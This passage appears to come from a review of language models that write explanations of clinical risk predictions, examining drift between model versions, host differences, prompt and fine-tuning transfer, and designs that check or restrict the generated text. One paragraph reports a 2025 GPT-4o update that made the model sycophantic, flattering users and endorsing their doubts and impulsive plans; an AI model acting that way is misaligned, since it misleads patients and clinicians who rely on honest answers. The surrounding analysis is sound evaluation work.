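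The serving software, which controls the batches, the arithmetic and the default settings, can also change the explanation. Mei and colleagues cite experiments in which changing this software altered the output even though the parameters and sampling settings stayed the same. One default setting is a *presence penalty*, which makes words that have already appeared less likely. Mei and colleagues found in earlier work that the developer of one model applies a fairly strong penalty on its own service. In a narrative, this could make the model less likely to repeat "creatinine" and more likely to use vaguer wording such as "this marker".

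Finally, the software wraps every prompt in a *template*, a fixed pattern of markers that separates the system prompt, the user's text and the answer. If the template changes, the model receives different input even though the hospital's prompt is the same. The French website had a related problem with system prompts. Its open-weight models ran without one at first, while commercial models usually came with their own, and one open-weight model needed a custom system prompt to perform comparably.

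### The same open-weight model at different hosts

Hospitals can also pay a company to host an open-weight model, and several companies often offer the same one. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 hosted copies of four Llama models at nine companies against the parameters Meta had released. Eleven copies produced detectably different text. One company's Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did, so changing host could have had as large an effect as changing model. Only two of the companies disclosed any alteration that would affect the output.

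Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies, and all of its copies passed. The paper discloses this, and two competitors also passed every test. The companies may have changed their practices since then, but hosts still differ. Of the 37 hosted copies in Mei and colleagues' 2026 study, eight used 4-bit compression, 15 used 8 bits and four used 16. The hosts did not state the precision of the other ten.

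*Token Arena* (2026) measured how the host affects accuracy by comparing 19 hosted copies of gpt-oss-120B, the open-weight model that came second in the intensive-care study. The best and worst differed by 4.8 points on a combined quality score and by 9.5 points on a mathematics competition. The competition has only 30 problems, so 9.5 points is about three problems, and part of the gap could be chance. Artificial Analysis now publishes an index of how much of this model's accuracy each host preserves. None of these figures comes from narratives, but they are a good reason to treat the host as part of the explainer model's identity.

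### Repeated runs in biomedical work

Watter and colleagues tested how consistently language models annotate biomedical datasets with details such as the organism, tissue and cell line. They ran six models five times each on identical inputs and compared the resulting sets of annotations, using the same formula as feature overlap. The average overlap ranged from 0.784 to 0.908 across models. If two runs produce equally many annotations, this means that 5% to 12% of the entries from one run are missing from the other. The team left temperature and seed at the providers' defaults, so random sampling probably accounts for some of the variation between runs.

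Five of the six models had similar average scores, and Watter and colleagues conclude that a user can replace the model without redesigning the system. That conclusion is reasonable for average quality, but anyone comparing two models entry by entry would first have to allow for how much each model's own output varies between runs.

Aronson and colleagues tried much harder to get the same answers every time. They asked GPT-4 whether scientific articles contained laboratory evidence about a particular genetic variant and, if so, whether the evidence suggested the variant was harmful or harmless. Between December 2023 and February 2024, they ran the same 72 articles 29 times at temperature zero, using three versions of GPT-4. For the last 20 runs, all on GPT-4 Turbo, they also fixed the seed. OpenAI returns a code, the *system fingerprint*, that is meant to identify the configuration of its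 servers, and this code was the same every time.

The results still varied.

| Measure over the last 20 runs | Average | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Articles with evidence that GPT-4 found | 92.2% | 2.0 |
| "Evidence present" labels that were right | 95.6% | 2.0 |
| "Harmful" labels that were right | 74.0% | 5.0 |
| "Harmless" labels that were right | 76.6% | 8.6 |

GPT-4 used the "harmless" label for only about ten articles per run, so one article more or less could move the last figure by several points. Its errors were fairly mild. In all 20 runs, it never labelled harmful evidence as harmless or the reverse, and its mistakes involved the category for intermediate or inconclusive evidence.

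Aronson and colleagues had expected a single run to be enough, but after these results they warned that a hospital could mistake a lucky run for good performance. The 30 *NEURON* runs described earlier were more consistent, so results can be more stable when the task is narrow and the model suits it.

The study is weaker evidence of drift. Performance seemed to change from day to day until late January 2024 and then settle. But the researchers had run GPT-4 Turbo only twice before then, on different days, and had updated their connecting software in between. They acknowledge that ordinary variation between runs could explain the apparent drift.

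### GPT-4 in the spring of 2023

The best-known study of drift, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), compared how the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 answered the same questions and found large differences.

| Task | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Telling prime numbers from composite ones | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| US medical licensing questions | 86.6% | 82.4% |
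| Computer code that ran exactly as delivered | 52% | 10% |
| The same code with surrounding text removed | 52% | 70% |

Chen and colleagues' data support the common objection that GPT-4's result for prime numbers shows a change in behaviour, not a loss of ability. The result had received much attention as a sign that the model was getting worse. The prompt asked GPT-4 to think step by step. The March version did so and wrote 638 characters on average, whereas the June version wrote about four, usually just "No". The June version called almost every number composite, which gives about 50% accuracy when half the numbers are prime. Without the request for step-by-step reasoning, the March version scored only 59.6%.

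The June version added formatting marks around its code, so most of its programs no longer ran as delivered. With the marks removed, its code was better than the earlier version's.

This objection is not very reassuring for an explainer model. A clinician reads what the model writes, and a narrative that leaves out the directions of the attributions is no better because the model could have stated them. Software that expects a particular format will also fail if the format changes, whatever the reason. GPT-4 put its answer in square brackets exactly as requested in 99.5% of cases in March but only 0.5% in June, mostly because it had started to capitalise the word inside the brackets.

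The medical questions most closely resemble replacing an explainer model. GPT-4's score fell by only 4.2 points, but 12.2% of its answers changed. Between 4.2% and 8.2% of its answers must therefore have gone from right to wrong, and up to 4% from wrong to right. GPT-3.5's score fell by less than a point, although 27.9% of its answers changed.

Chen and colleagues also used an opinion survey to separate drift from ordinary variation. When they ran the same version of GPT-3.5 twice, 2.8% of the answers differed for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. Between the two versions, 27% differed, so random variation cannot account for most of the change. The models are now obsolete, but this comparison is still a good way to check whether an update has had an effect beyond chance.

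### Later evidence of drift

Drift can also improve a model's answers. *The temporal changes in GPT-4 performance on UKMLA practice questions* (Baskaran, Sirikonda and colleagues, 2026) tested "GPT-4" in ChatGPT on 191 questions from a British medical exam in June 2023 and again in December 2024. Its score rose from 88.0% to 93.7% with multiple-choice options, and from 68.1% to 81.7% without them. The paper gives a p-value of 1.00 for the second rise, which must be a mistake, because 26 more correct answers could hardly be due to chance. The researchers asked each question only once per round and could not tell what OpenAI had changed.

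A better overall score can hide a decline on some tasks. In *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark*, Moëll, Farestam and Beskow (2025) tested two dated versions of Claude 3.5. The later version scored 75.2 overall, compared with 69.7 for the earlier one. The whole improvement came from a 17-point rise on a set of translated yes-or-no questions, which they consider their least reliable test. The score on emergency cases fell from 94.6% to 90.7%, or by about 18 questions out of 464. A hospital that looked only at the overall score might have welcomed the update without noticing this decline.

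These studies compare only two dates or versions. *Human-anchored longitudinal comparison of generative AI with a bias-calibrated LLM-as-judge* (Wiese, 2026) followed three unnamed services for ten weeks, with an analysis plan fixed in advance. Each service answered the same 240 prompts every week, and raters scored the answers for correctness without knowing which service had written them. One service stayed stable, one improved, and one became clearly worse between weeks 5 and 7. The third service's consistency on sensitive questions fell from 0.91 in week 4 to 0.75 in week 7, then recovered to 0.88 by week 10. Checking only in weeks 4 and 10 would have missed most of this dip.

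Wiese stresses that the study cannot explain the changes. The service that improved was an openly available model on public servers. A model with fixed parameters does not improve by itself, so the host may have installed a newer version or changed its settings, but the paper does not establish either. The prompts covered facts, reasoning, summaries, code, strict formats and safety, but not explanations of clinical predictions.

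A change in tone can do harm even if the facts stay correct. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT and withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and endorsing their doubts and impulsive plans. OpenAI later said its standard evaluations and early user tests had looked good, although some expert testers had felt something was wrong. A tool that used an earlier dated snapshot would not have received this update. An explainer model that changed in the same way might reassure an anxious patient too much or agree with a doctor's first guess, even if its sign accuracy stayed the same.

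### One name for several models

Updating a model without changing its name also makes published evidence harder to use. *Same Name, Moving Target* (Zhang, 2026) criticised a review of language models in mental health care that had combined results for "GPT-4". Between 2023 and 2026, this name covered several snapshots that behaved differently, and many studies reported only that they had used "ChatGPT". The combined result therefore matches "no single system a clinician could deploy".

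Johnson, Leung and Chan (2026) accept much of this in *Authors' Reply*. They describe their review's combined result as an average over closely related models, and note that treatments in medical reviews are rarely identical either. They also correct Zhang on one point, since their appendix does list versions and test dates where the original studies reported them. But an average over several snapshots is of limited use to a hospital, which has to install one of them. Published scores for explainer models are also of limited use, because a 2024 result for "GPT-4o" may not hold for the version that a hospital can call today.

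No published study appears to have kept the attributions fixed and compared the narratives that successive versions of the same model write from them. The closest evidence is the two Mistral Large results described earlier, but they come from different data and prompts. The studies of exams, code and surveys make it likely that narratives drift too, but they don't measure how often an update would reverse a stated direction or add an unsupported cause.

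## What customising the explainer does to its replaceability

A hospital will probably customise a language model before using it, for example by writing detailed instructions, showing it sample narratives, supplying clinical guidelines or fine-tuning it on the hospital's own material. Developers do this work while watching one model's output, so some of it may be lost when the hospital replaces that model. Instructions are the easiest part to carry over, and fine-tuning is the hardest.

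### Instructions

Any language model can receive the same instructions, but developers usually write them by running one model, noticing its mistakes and adding lines to prevent them. The finished prompt is therefore partly tailored to that model's weaknesses. Suppose the current model keeps leaving out the ward patient's normal oxygen saturation, and the developer adds "Always emphasise the factors that lowered the risk". A replacement that would have mentioned the oxygen saturation anyway might now begin with it and make a 35% risk sound reassuring.

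*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) tested this kind of transfer among 11 models, using a prompt optimised for each. The task was to decide whether one statement follows from another. Prompts borrowed from another model lowered accuracy by only 1.4 percentage points on average, compared with the receiving model's original prompt, but they changed about 10% of individual answers.

Prompts transferred better in other experiments. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), moving a prompt to another model improved puzzle-solving in 31 of 49 cases, worsened it in 16 and had no effect in two. *No Loss, No Gain* (2025) reports that prompts optimised for DeepSeek-V3 usually helped Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1 too, though generally by less, and in a few cases they did worse than the starting prompt. Transfer worked best in creative writing, where prompts borrowed from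 another model kept 84% to 112% of the gains in variety and novelty that a model's own optimised prompts achieved (*One Model, Many Modes*, 2026). But many of an explainer's instructions are meant to prevent specific errors, and these probably transfer less easily than instructions that encourage variety.

Staying with the same provider may not avoid the problem. *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (2026) cites a study in which the best prompt templates did not transfer even between models of the same family. After a swap, a hospital can start from its old instructions but has to check that each line still helps, which is much easier if the developers noted which mistake each line was meant to prevent.

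### Worked examples

A few sample narratives in the prompt show the model what style and length to aim for. *Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, 2024) tested this on SHAP explanations about house prices, poisonous mushrooms, malicious PDF files and school results. GPT-4o wrote the narratives and also graded them for accuracy, completeness and fluency (here, similarity to the style of the hand-written samples). A formula based on word count scored conciseness.

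The researchers wrote some of the examples by hand. GPT-4o generated the others, and the software kept only those with perfect grades for accuracy, completeness and fluency, and at least 3.5 out of 4 for conciseness.

| Examples in the prompt | Accuracy | Completeness | Fluency | Conciseness | Total (of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.00 | 4.00 | 2.47 | 0.85 | 11.32 |
| 1 hand-written | 3.29 | 3.51 | 3.62 | 3.75 | 14.17 |
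| 5 hand-written | 3.11 | 3.29 | 3.64 | 3.67 | 13.71 |
| 1 hand-written, 3 generated | 3.80 | 3.80 | 3.70 | 3.73 | 15.03 |
| 5 hand-written, 5 generated | 3.38 | 3.42 | 3.91 | 3.98 | 14.69 |

A narrative gets 4 for accuracy if everything it states is right and 0 otherwise, so an average score of 3.29 means that about 82% passed. With instructions alone, every narrative was accurate and complete, but most were far too long. Adding a single hand-written example largely fixed the length and style but reduced accuracy somewhat.

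Part of that loss may come from the grader. It failed every narrative in one of the two PDF datasets, probably because the hand-written examples used relative terms such as "larger" and the grader had no data on typical file sizes. But the prompt for writing the narratives also lacked this data, so GPT-4o had no basis for describing a file as larger than usual. Examples can therefore lead a model to make claims that its prompt doesn't support.

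The benefit of generated examples is also less certain than it appears from the table. The two settings with the highest totals, which combine one hand-written example with one or three generated ones, both scored 3.80 for accuracy. But their scores in the paper's breakdown by dataset average 3.21, slightly below the score for one hand-written example alone. The overall figures probably leave out some of the harder datasets.

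After a swap, the hand-written examples are still correct, but the hospital has to check how closely the new model imitates them. It should replace the generated examples, because GPT-4o both wrote and selected them. If the grader changes, the hospital needs to check that too, because Zytek and colleagues adjusted the grader's instructions until GPT-4o agreed with human grades in 96% of test cases.

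Examples often work on other models. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) shortened example-based prompts for each of six models as far as they would still work, then tried them on the other five. Most still worked, but one prompt shortened for Qwen 2.5 32B failed on every other model. *Who Are You Explaining To?* (Musicco, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt Explingo with Qwen 3.6 as the writer and Gemma 4 as the grader. Almost all the directions in the new version's narratives about diabetes and stroke were correct, but the study did not run GPT-4o on the same cases, so the effect of the swap is unknown.

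### Retrieved guidelines

Some explainer tools use *retrieval* to find relevant passages for the prompt, as Pap and Oniga's chat assistant does. *NEURON* retrieves from a collection that includes patients' notes, a standard medical vocabulary and a short entry for each of the 18 inputs, giving its usual direction of effect and a threshold from the medical literature. A judge model gave the resulting narratives an overall score of 0.807, compared with 0.558 for a plain text version of the SHAP values. The comparison doesn't show how much retrieval contributed, because the team did not test narratives written without it.

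A hospital that replaces the explainer model can keep the documents and the search index, which *NEURON* builds with a separate embedding model. But it has to check what the new model does when a guideline and an attribution disagree, because the medical knowledge that retrieval adds also gives the model more reasons to override a surprising attribution. For example, *NEURON*'s entry for systolic blood pressure lists 90 mmHg or lower as abnormal. The ward patient's pressure is 94, yet the predictive model counted it as raising the risk. One explainer model might report the attribution, while another might follow the guideline and call the blood pressure reassuring.

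### Fine-tuning

*Fine-tuning* continues a model's training on new material and so changes the model itself. Bokstaller, Altheimer and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing ML Model Interpretability*, fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 13B to explain predictions about the health of rechargeable batteries. They trained it in three steps:

1. Nine documents about SHAP and nine about batteries.
2. A written summary of the researchers' own SHAP analysis of the battery data.
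3. Automatically generated questions and answers, each with the 20 most important features, their values and their attributions.

The first step lowered the model's perplexity on unseen text by 8% for SHAP and 12% for batteries, and the second had almost no effect. The third had the largest effect, cutting the *loss*, a measure of how badly the model predicts the reference answers, from 2.31 to 1.12 on separate test questions. On the usual scale, this means the model's typical probability for each correct word fragment rose from about 10% to 33%. But the training and test questions came from the same automatic process, so some of this gain may come from learning the format of the answers. The researchers did not measure sign accuracy, and they report that the chatbot still sometimes made things up.

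Sixty-one people also rated a SHAP chart, an explanation from the original Llama 2 and one from the fine-tuned version. The fine-tuned version scored highest for clarity, interpretability and ease of reading, especially among people with little experience of AI. But everyone saw the three in that order, so they had already seen two explanations of the same values before they reached the fine-tuned one. The paper concludes that prompting alone could not have achieved enough accuracy, but it did not test a better prompt or a stronger model.

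The training method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), shows why the result can't move to another model. It leaves each original table of parameters $W$ unchanged and learns a small correction from two narrow tables, $B$ and $A$. Leaving out a constant factor, the new table is

$$W'=W+BA$$

A typical table in Llama 2 13B has 5,120 rows and 5,120 columns, or about 26 million numbers. With the researchers' settings, $B$ and $A$ together have about 82,000, or 0.3% as many. The correction therefore takes little compute to train and little space to store, but it works only when added to the $W$ it was trained with. Another model has different numbers in its tables, and often tables of a different size. A hospital that changes models can reuse its training documents, but it has to repeat the training and all the tests.

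Fine-tuning can also make a model dependent on one style of prompt. In a study of offensive language in Danish, *On the Effectiveness and Limitations of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) fine-tuned models on one style of prompt and tested them on ten others. Models trained on a strict answer format, such as multiple choice, hardly worked with any other style. A hospital using such a model might have to retrain it even to change the prompt.

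### The same facts for patients and clinicians?

Some tools adapt their explanations to the reader. In *ProfileXAI*, Corrales, Ferro Sánchez and colleagues (2025) wrote explanations about heart disease and thyroid cancer for engineers, medical experts and lay readers. A language model standing in for these readers rated the explanations between 3.5 and 4.1 out of 5 on average. The researchers did not check whether the three versions of an explanation contained the same facts.

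Musicco and colleagues measured this for predictions of diabetes and stroke. Their system, XstrAI, uses a language model in three roles to plan, write and review each narrative, with up to two rounds of revision. Every version starts from the same record of the patient's data and attributions. For comparison, they also gave Qwen and Gemma a single prompt that named the intended reader. The table shows percentage agreement with the record, based on extraction by a language model.

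| Version | Values | Directions | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| XstrAI, for clinicians | 99.8 | 100.0 | 98.9 |
| XstrAI, for patients | 0.0 | 69.8 | 78.9 |
| Single prompt, for patients, Qwen | 78.2 | 99.2 | 96.1 |
| Single prompt, for patients, Gemma | 97.2 | 99.1 | 89.1 |

XstrAI's two versions do not present the same facts. The patient version deliberately leaves out the measured values, which is reasonable if patients would find them confusing. It also moves features that a patient can change, such as weight, up by an average of 0.6 places and moves others, such as age, down by 0.3. Musicco and colleagues consider this a legitimate adaptation. It is legitimate if the text describes the features it moves up as things the patient can change, but it misinforms a patient who reads that weight was the main reason for the prediction when the main reason was age.

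The low figure for directions is harder to defend. It may include vague directions as well as wrong ones. In one draft, the heading "Why the model said that" covered all the top features, although two of them had lowered the predicted risk. The reviewer caught this mistake, but similar problems seem to have remained, given the final figures. These problems are avoidable in simple language, since both single-prompt versions got about 99% of directions right.

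Three judge models still ranked XstrAI's patient narratives first, and XstrAI beat the single-prompt Qwen version in about 84% of comparisons. A hospital choosing by these rankings would have picked the version that agreed least with the attributions.

The two single-prompt rows also show the effect of a swap on clinical data. Given the same instruction to write for patients, Gemma nearly always included the measured values, while Qwen left many out. A hospital with separate versions for patients and clinicians therefore has to test both after a swap and compare them with each other.

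### One shared prompt, or the best prompt for each model?

The choice of prompt can decide which model scores best in a comparison, because prompts suit some models better than others. Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, tested six models on seven benchmarks with a standard prompt and with four other prompting methods. When they used the best method for each model, the ranking of the models changed on five of the seven benchmarks.

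The clearest medical example is a benchmark in which models calculate clinical values from patients' notes. With the standard prompt, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 34.0% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 21.0%. With each model's best prompt, o3-mini scored 34.7% and Claude 35.3%. Claude improved because its prompt told it to reason step by step, which o3-mini does by default. Almost all of the original 13-point gap came from the prompt, and the remaining difference is too small to show which model is better.

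Let $q(m,p)$ be the quality of model $m$'s narratives with prompt $p$. A hospital uses model $A$ with a prompt $p_A$ tuned to it, and is considering model $B$. Two differences matter:

$$\text{swap only}=q(B,p_A)-q(A,p_A)$$

$$\text{swap and retune}=q(B,p_B)-q(A,p_A)$$

The first is what patients and clinicians would experience if the hospital changed only the model. The second is what the hospital could achieve by also writing a new prompt, $p_B$. If the first is negative and the second positive, the new model is worth having only if the hospital also writes the new prompt.

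Most published comparisons use one shared prompt that isn't tailored to either model, so they measure neither difference. Van den Bulck and colleagues, for example, gave all five models the same prompts. This is fair in that every model had the same task, but it doesn't show how well each could have done with its own prompt. The strong interaction between prompt and model in the electricity study suggests that results with tailored prompts could differ considerably.

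Comparing two models, each with its best prompt, is fair only if both prompts have had the same amount of tuning. A team that has spent months on its current prompt and an afternoon on the new one will probably underrate the new model. The best prompt in a small test may also have scored highest by chance. If 90% of narratives are correct, the score from a test of 50 has a standard error of about 4 points, which could decide the ranking of ten prompts. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) confirms that the top-ranked prompt often changes when tests are small. The final comparison should therefore use cases the team did not use to choose the prompts.

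### How much control each kind of model gives

How long customisation lasts also depends on who controls the model. *Decoding* is the step that turns a model's word probabilities into text, and temperature is one of its settings.

| Control over | Hosted model | Open-weight model on the hospital's own machine |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | only through the provider's fine-tuning service, if it has one | the hospital can fine-tune or compress the model |
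| Decoding | the settings that the provider offers and applies | all settings, including the arithmetic |
| Version | a dated snapshot, until the provider retires it | the stored file, for as long as the hospital keeps it |

A prompt tuned to a hosted snapshot may need retuning when the provider retires that snapshot. A fine-tuned open-weight model would take more work to replace, but the hospital can decide when to replace it. Heavy customisation is therefore less risky with an open-weight model, although running one locally has its own costs. The hospital may also be slower to adopt better models, because it would have to repeat the fine-tuning for each one.

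### A local explainer that never saw the attributions

*SHIELD* (Alili, McKane and colleagues, 2026) describes a clinical tool whose explainer model runs locally and has very little customisation. The tool reads radiology reports to find patients whose cancer has spread to the long bones of the arms or legs. A classifier sorts each report into one of three classes: no referral, referral to a bone cancer specialist, or urgent referral because a bone has broken or may soon break. Llama 3.1 8B then writes the explanation on servers that the institution controls, which keeps patient data away from outside companies. The model runs at a temperature of 0.3, with one fixed instruction for each class and no examples.

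Llama receives the report and the predicted class but no attributions, and is instructed to find wording in the report that supports the class. Alili and colleagues state that they did not intend to explain the classifier's inner workings. Llama tries to justify the label, and would do so even if the label were wrong. Among the 84 test reports, the classifier labelled five of 18 urgent cases as ordinary referrals and four of 29 ordinary referrals as urgent, so Llama would be instructed to support the wrong class in those nine cases.

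The instruction can also influence the facts given in an explanation. For urgent cases, the model is told to give findings that suggest referral "due to risk of pathological fracture", meaning a break in diseased bone. In one printed example, the patient already had such a fracture. Llama's explanation correctly includes this at first, but ends by describing the fracture as "potential" and the patient as "at risk" of one, much like the wording of the instruction.

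Alili and colleagues tested the explanations by comparing 199 terms from Llama's text with a specialist's list of 74. Only 13 terms appeared in both, an overlap of 5% by the formula used earlier for features. This figure understates the agreement, because many of the other terms had similar meanings. The researchers use embedding scores to show this, but those scores overstate the similarity. For example, "soft tissue mass" and "marrow infiltration" score 0.85, although they are different findings.

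Replacing Llama in this tool would be easy, because the only customisation is three short instructions. Checking the replacement would be much harder, because a new model could quote different phrases from the same report, and without attributions nobody could tell which phrases had influenced the classifier.

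## Designs that limit what the language model can change

Replacing the language model later is less risky if a hospital leaves fewer decisions to it. The table lists four designs, roughly in order of how much freedom they give the model.

| Design | What the language model decides | What a replacement can change |
|---|---|---|
| Free prose | all the wording, including numbers and directions | anything in the narrative |
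| Prose around program-written figures | the connecting sentences | added causes, advice and tone |
| Prose that a checker can reject | all the wording that passes the check | whatever the checker misses or ignores |
| Choice of explanation only | which explanation to display, and for which patient | the choice, but not the content |

### Prose limited only by instructions

Most explainer tools leave all the wording to the language model and rely on the prompt to prevent mistakes. *ContextualSHAP* (2025) describes one such tool, which adds text written by ChatGPT to SHAP charts. In early trials, ChatGPT sometimes confused E[f(X)], the average prediction, with f(x), the prediction being explained. For the ward patient, that would mean reporting a risk of 20% instead of 35%. The developers added a "guard prompt" that defines the symbols and states that a prediction is not a diagnosis.

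Such instructions make mistakes less likely, but nothing in the software prevents them. He and Martens print a narrative about a school pupil that gives one wrong value and one wrong direction and puts two features in the wrong order, even though the prompt contained detailed rules on format and content.

### Figures written by a program

In a stricter design, an ordinary program writes all the numerical content and the language model adds only short connecting paragraphs. *Provenance Before Prose* (2026) describes such a system for statistical reports. If the model's reply is malformed or lacks a required section, the system produces no report. A hospital that installed an unsuitable replacement model would therefore notice the failure, which is better than receiving a report with a hidden gap.

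In a looser version of this design, the language model picks the values and the program puts them into sentences, so a badly chosen value still appears in a correct-looking sentence. The stricter version fixes each claim's source, numbers, direction and permitted strength before the language model writes anything. For the ward patient, the program would print that creatinine added 9 percentage points, but the language model could still write next to it that the patient is probably dehydrated, unless another rule prevented this.

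### Checking the prose before anyone reads it

A developer can also let the explainer model write freely and then check the result. *A Two-Stage LLM Framework for Accessible and Verified XAI Explanations* (Mermigkis, Metaxakis and colleagues, 2026) uses a second language model as the checker. The checker compares the narrative with the attributions, looks for contradictions, omissions and unsupported claims, and accepts or rejects the narrative with a reason. If the narrative is rejected, the explainer model receives the reason and tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts.

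Three open-weight models were tested both as writers and as checkers, and the narratives were judged by hand. Before any checking, 22% of the narratives by gpt-oss-20B were faulty, compared with 33% for DeepSeek-R1 14B and 41% for Qwen3 30B. Qwen was the worst writer but the best checker, and judged 95.2% of gpt-oss's narratives correctly. The published scores imply that it would have accepted about 27 of the 209 faulty narratives and rejected about 18 of the 731 good ones. About 4% of the accepted narratives would then be faulty.

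DeepSeek accepted too many faulty narratives to be a useful checker. If a hospital replaced Qwen with DeepSeek as its checker, more errors would reach readers even though the explainer model had not changed. Three of the five test tasks concerned how much each feature matters to a predictive model in general, not why it made one prediction, so the results are weak evidence about reversed directions in a single patient's narrative.

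He and Martens made the check more mechanical by using the extraction method described earlier. In the simplest version, the explainer model receives only a list of errors, such as "wrong direction for age". In another, an ordinary program also writes the correction. A third version adds a language model as a critic, which suggests ways to make the text flow better. The explainer model can revise the narrative twice.

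They tried this with five language models, each filling every role in its own system. All five started from the same 100 narratives about exams, football awards, credit, diabetes and stroke. An older DeepSeek model had written these, and He and Martens chose the worst of its four attempts. About 30 contained an error. The table shows how many still did after the revisions, and the average cost of processing one narrative.

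| Model | List of errors only | With corrections | With corrections and style critic | Cost (euro cents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 8 | 25 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5 | 6 | 10 | 24 | 0.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 14 | 7 | 24 | 0.1 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 21 | 5 | 41 | 0.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 23 | 12 | 35 | 0.01 |

With corrections, sign accuracy rose from 94–96% to 98–100%, and rank accuracy from 85–91% to 93–98%. The corrections also fixed most of the plausible falsehoods, the most common kind of error in Van den Bulck and colleagues' study. For example, the first draft for one pupil presented a lack of family support as a disadvantage, although it had counted in the pupil's favour.

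The best version depended on the model. Claude could infer the right correction from a list of errors, but Mistral usually needed the correction written out. If a hospital using the simplest version replaced Claude with Mistral, faulty narratives would rise from 3 in 100 to 21 in 100. If it also switched on written corrections, the rate would be 5 in 100.

The style critic undid much of the improvement. One of its suggestions was to group all the favourable factors, which reads better but no longer follows the order of importance. With both this critic and the corrections, Mistral's rank accuracy fell from 90% to 77%.

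These counts are less certain than they look because the same extractor guided the revisions and scored the results, so any error it missed counted as corrected. He and Martens expect such misses to be rare, based on the earlier tests of GPT-4o as an extractor, but did not check for them. They did check for false alarms. When they allowed ten rounds instead of three, the extractor still reported errors in 27 narratives across the five models, and 23 of those reports were misreadings.

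One narrative got stuck for a different reason. It listed the features in the right order but introduced the least important one with "most critically". The system prompted Claude to reorder the sentences, which were already in order, so Claude changed nothing.

Cost is hardly an obstacle, since even Claude's revisions cost about two cents per narrative. Having all five models extract and vote roughly tripled Claude's cost but, in the simplest version, reduced its faulty narratives from three to one. Voting did not help DeepSeek, which was already the best extractor. Neither version checks the causes or advice that a narrative adds, so a replacement model can still change those.

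### Extra steps without the attributions

Systems that divide a task among several calls to a language model are often called *agentic*. The system by He and Martens improved faithfulness because one of its steps compares the text with the attributions. Without such a step, dividing the work can make an explanation less faithful.

*Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of explaining a predicted risk of death in intensive care. In one, Llama 3.2 3B, a very small open-weight model, wrote the explanation in a single step. In the other, the same model first interpreted the patient's data, then applied clinical guidelines, considered possible diagnoses and combined the results. Both versions received the measurements and the predicted risk but no SHAP values. The researchers could compare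 14 of the explanations with each patient's three largest attributions.

| Measure | Single step | Four steps |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with SHAP's top three features | 0.171 | 0.077 |
| Explanations that matched the predicted risk level | 92.9% | 78.6% |
| Use of clinical guidelines (0–1) | 0.143 | 0.762 |
| Plausibility (0–1) | 0.671 | 0.700 |

Neither version's explanations overlapped much with the features that most influenced the predictive model. An explanation that names three features and shares only one with SHAP's top three has an overlap of 0.2, and both averages were below that. The four-step version used guidelines far more and mentioned patient-specific data more often, but its explanations overlapped less with the features that had driven the prediction. A doctor might well prefer the four-step version's explanations but learn less from them about the predictive model.

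With 14 cases, the difference in overlap could be due to chance, and the difference in the number of explanations that matched the risk level is only two. A larger language model might also have done better. The result is still a useful warning, because the guideline step improved the quality that readers notice most easily. Zhu and colleagues recommend pairing such a system with a check against the attributions.

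### Explaining an untrained model

Another test measures whether a narrative depends on the attributions at all. In *DISSOLVR*, Ramani, Arora and colleagues (2026) applied this test to a tool that predicts how well chemicals dissolve. Their language model writes each explanation in six stages. It receives the predicted value only at the third stage, so that it has to analyse the SHAP values first. At the fifth stage, it checks its text against the evidence.

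For the test, they made a copy of the predictive model with random parameters, so the copy had learned nothing about chemistry. They generated explanations for both models using the same prompts. A language model that relied on general chemical knowledge would write much the same explanation for both. A judge model compared 30 pairs of explanations and rated their agreement on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 1.83, with 1.37 for the conclusions, 1.53 for the reasoning, 1.90 for the causes and 2.53 for the topics covered.

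These low scores suggest that the explanations did follow the evidence. But Ramani and colleagues report no comparison between two explanations of the same trained model, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement is ordinary variation between runs. The language model also received the predicted value, which changed as well, so text that justified the prediction without using the SHAP values would have changed too.

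A clinical version could avoid this problem by keeping the prediction fixed. For the ward patient, a tester could swap the attributions of creatinine (+0.09) and oxygen saturation (−0.04), which leaves the predicted risk at 0.35. A narrative that still describes creatinine as raising the risk is not following the attributions. The test checks only whether the text responds to the attributions, so it does not replace sign accuracy.

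Reader ratings are a poor substitute for such a test. Ramani and colleagues also asked 22 chemists to place each of 15 substances in one of five solubility ranges. The chemists were right 17.9% of the time, slightly less often than if they had guessed at random. They still rated the explanations 3.75 out of 5, and after reading them, they agreed with the predictions slightly more.

### A language model that only chooses the explanation

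The most restrictive design keeps the attributions away from the language model. Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla (2026), in *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare*, describe such a tool, the Explainability Assistant. Users ask questions about a decision tree that predicts heart disease from 13 measurements. The tool can show SHAP attributions, recalculate the prediction with different measurements, or find changes that would reverse it. Each question goes through four steps:

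1. The tool sends the language model the question, part of the earlier conversation and a description of 20 available functions.
2. The language model returns a list of *function calls*, which are requests to run particular functions, and a short description of what it is about to do.
3. The tool's own server runs the functions on the patient's record and the predictive model.
4. Fixed templates display the results, next to the description from step 2.

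If a doctor asks what the model predicted for patient 42 and which features contributed most, the language model should return these calls:

```
predict(patient_id=42)
feature_importance_patient(patient_id=42)
```

The results never go back to the language model, in that turn or any later one. The numbers pass straight from the function to the template, so the language model cannot reverse the direction of an attribution or round a value badly. Two language models that return the same function calls therefore produce identical explanations, apart from the short description. That description can still contain a false statement, but the language model writes it without access to the results.

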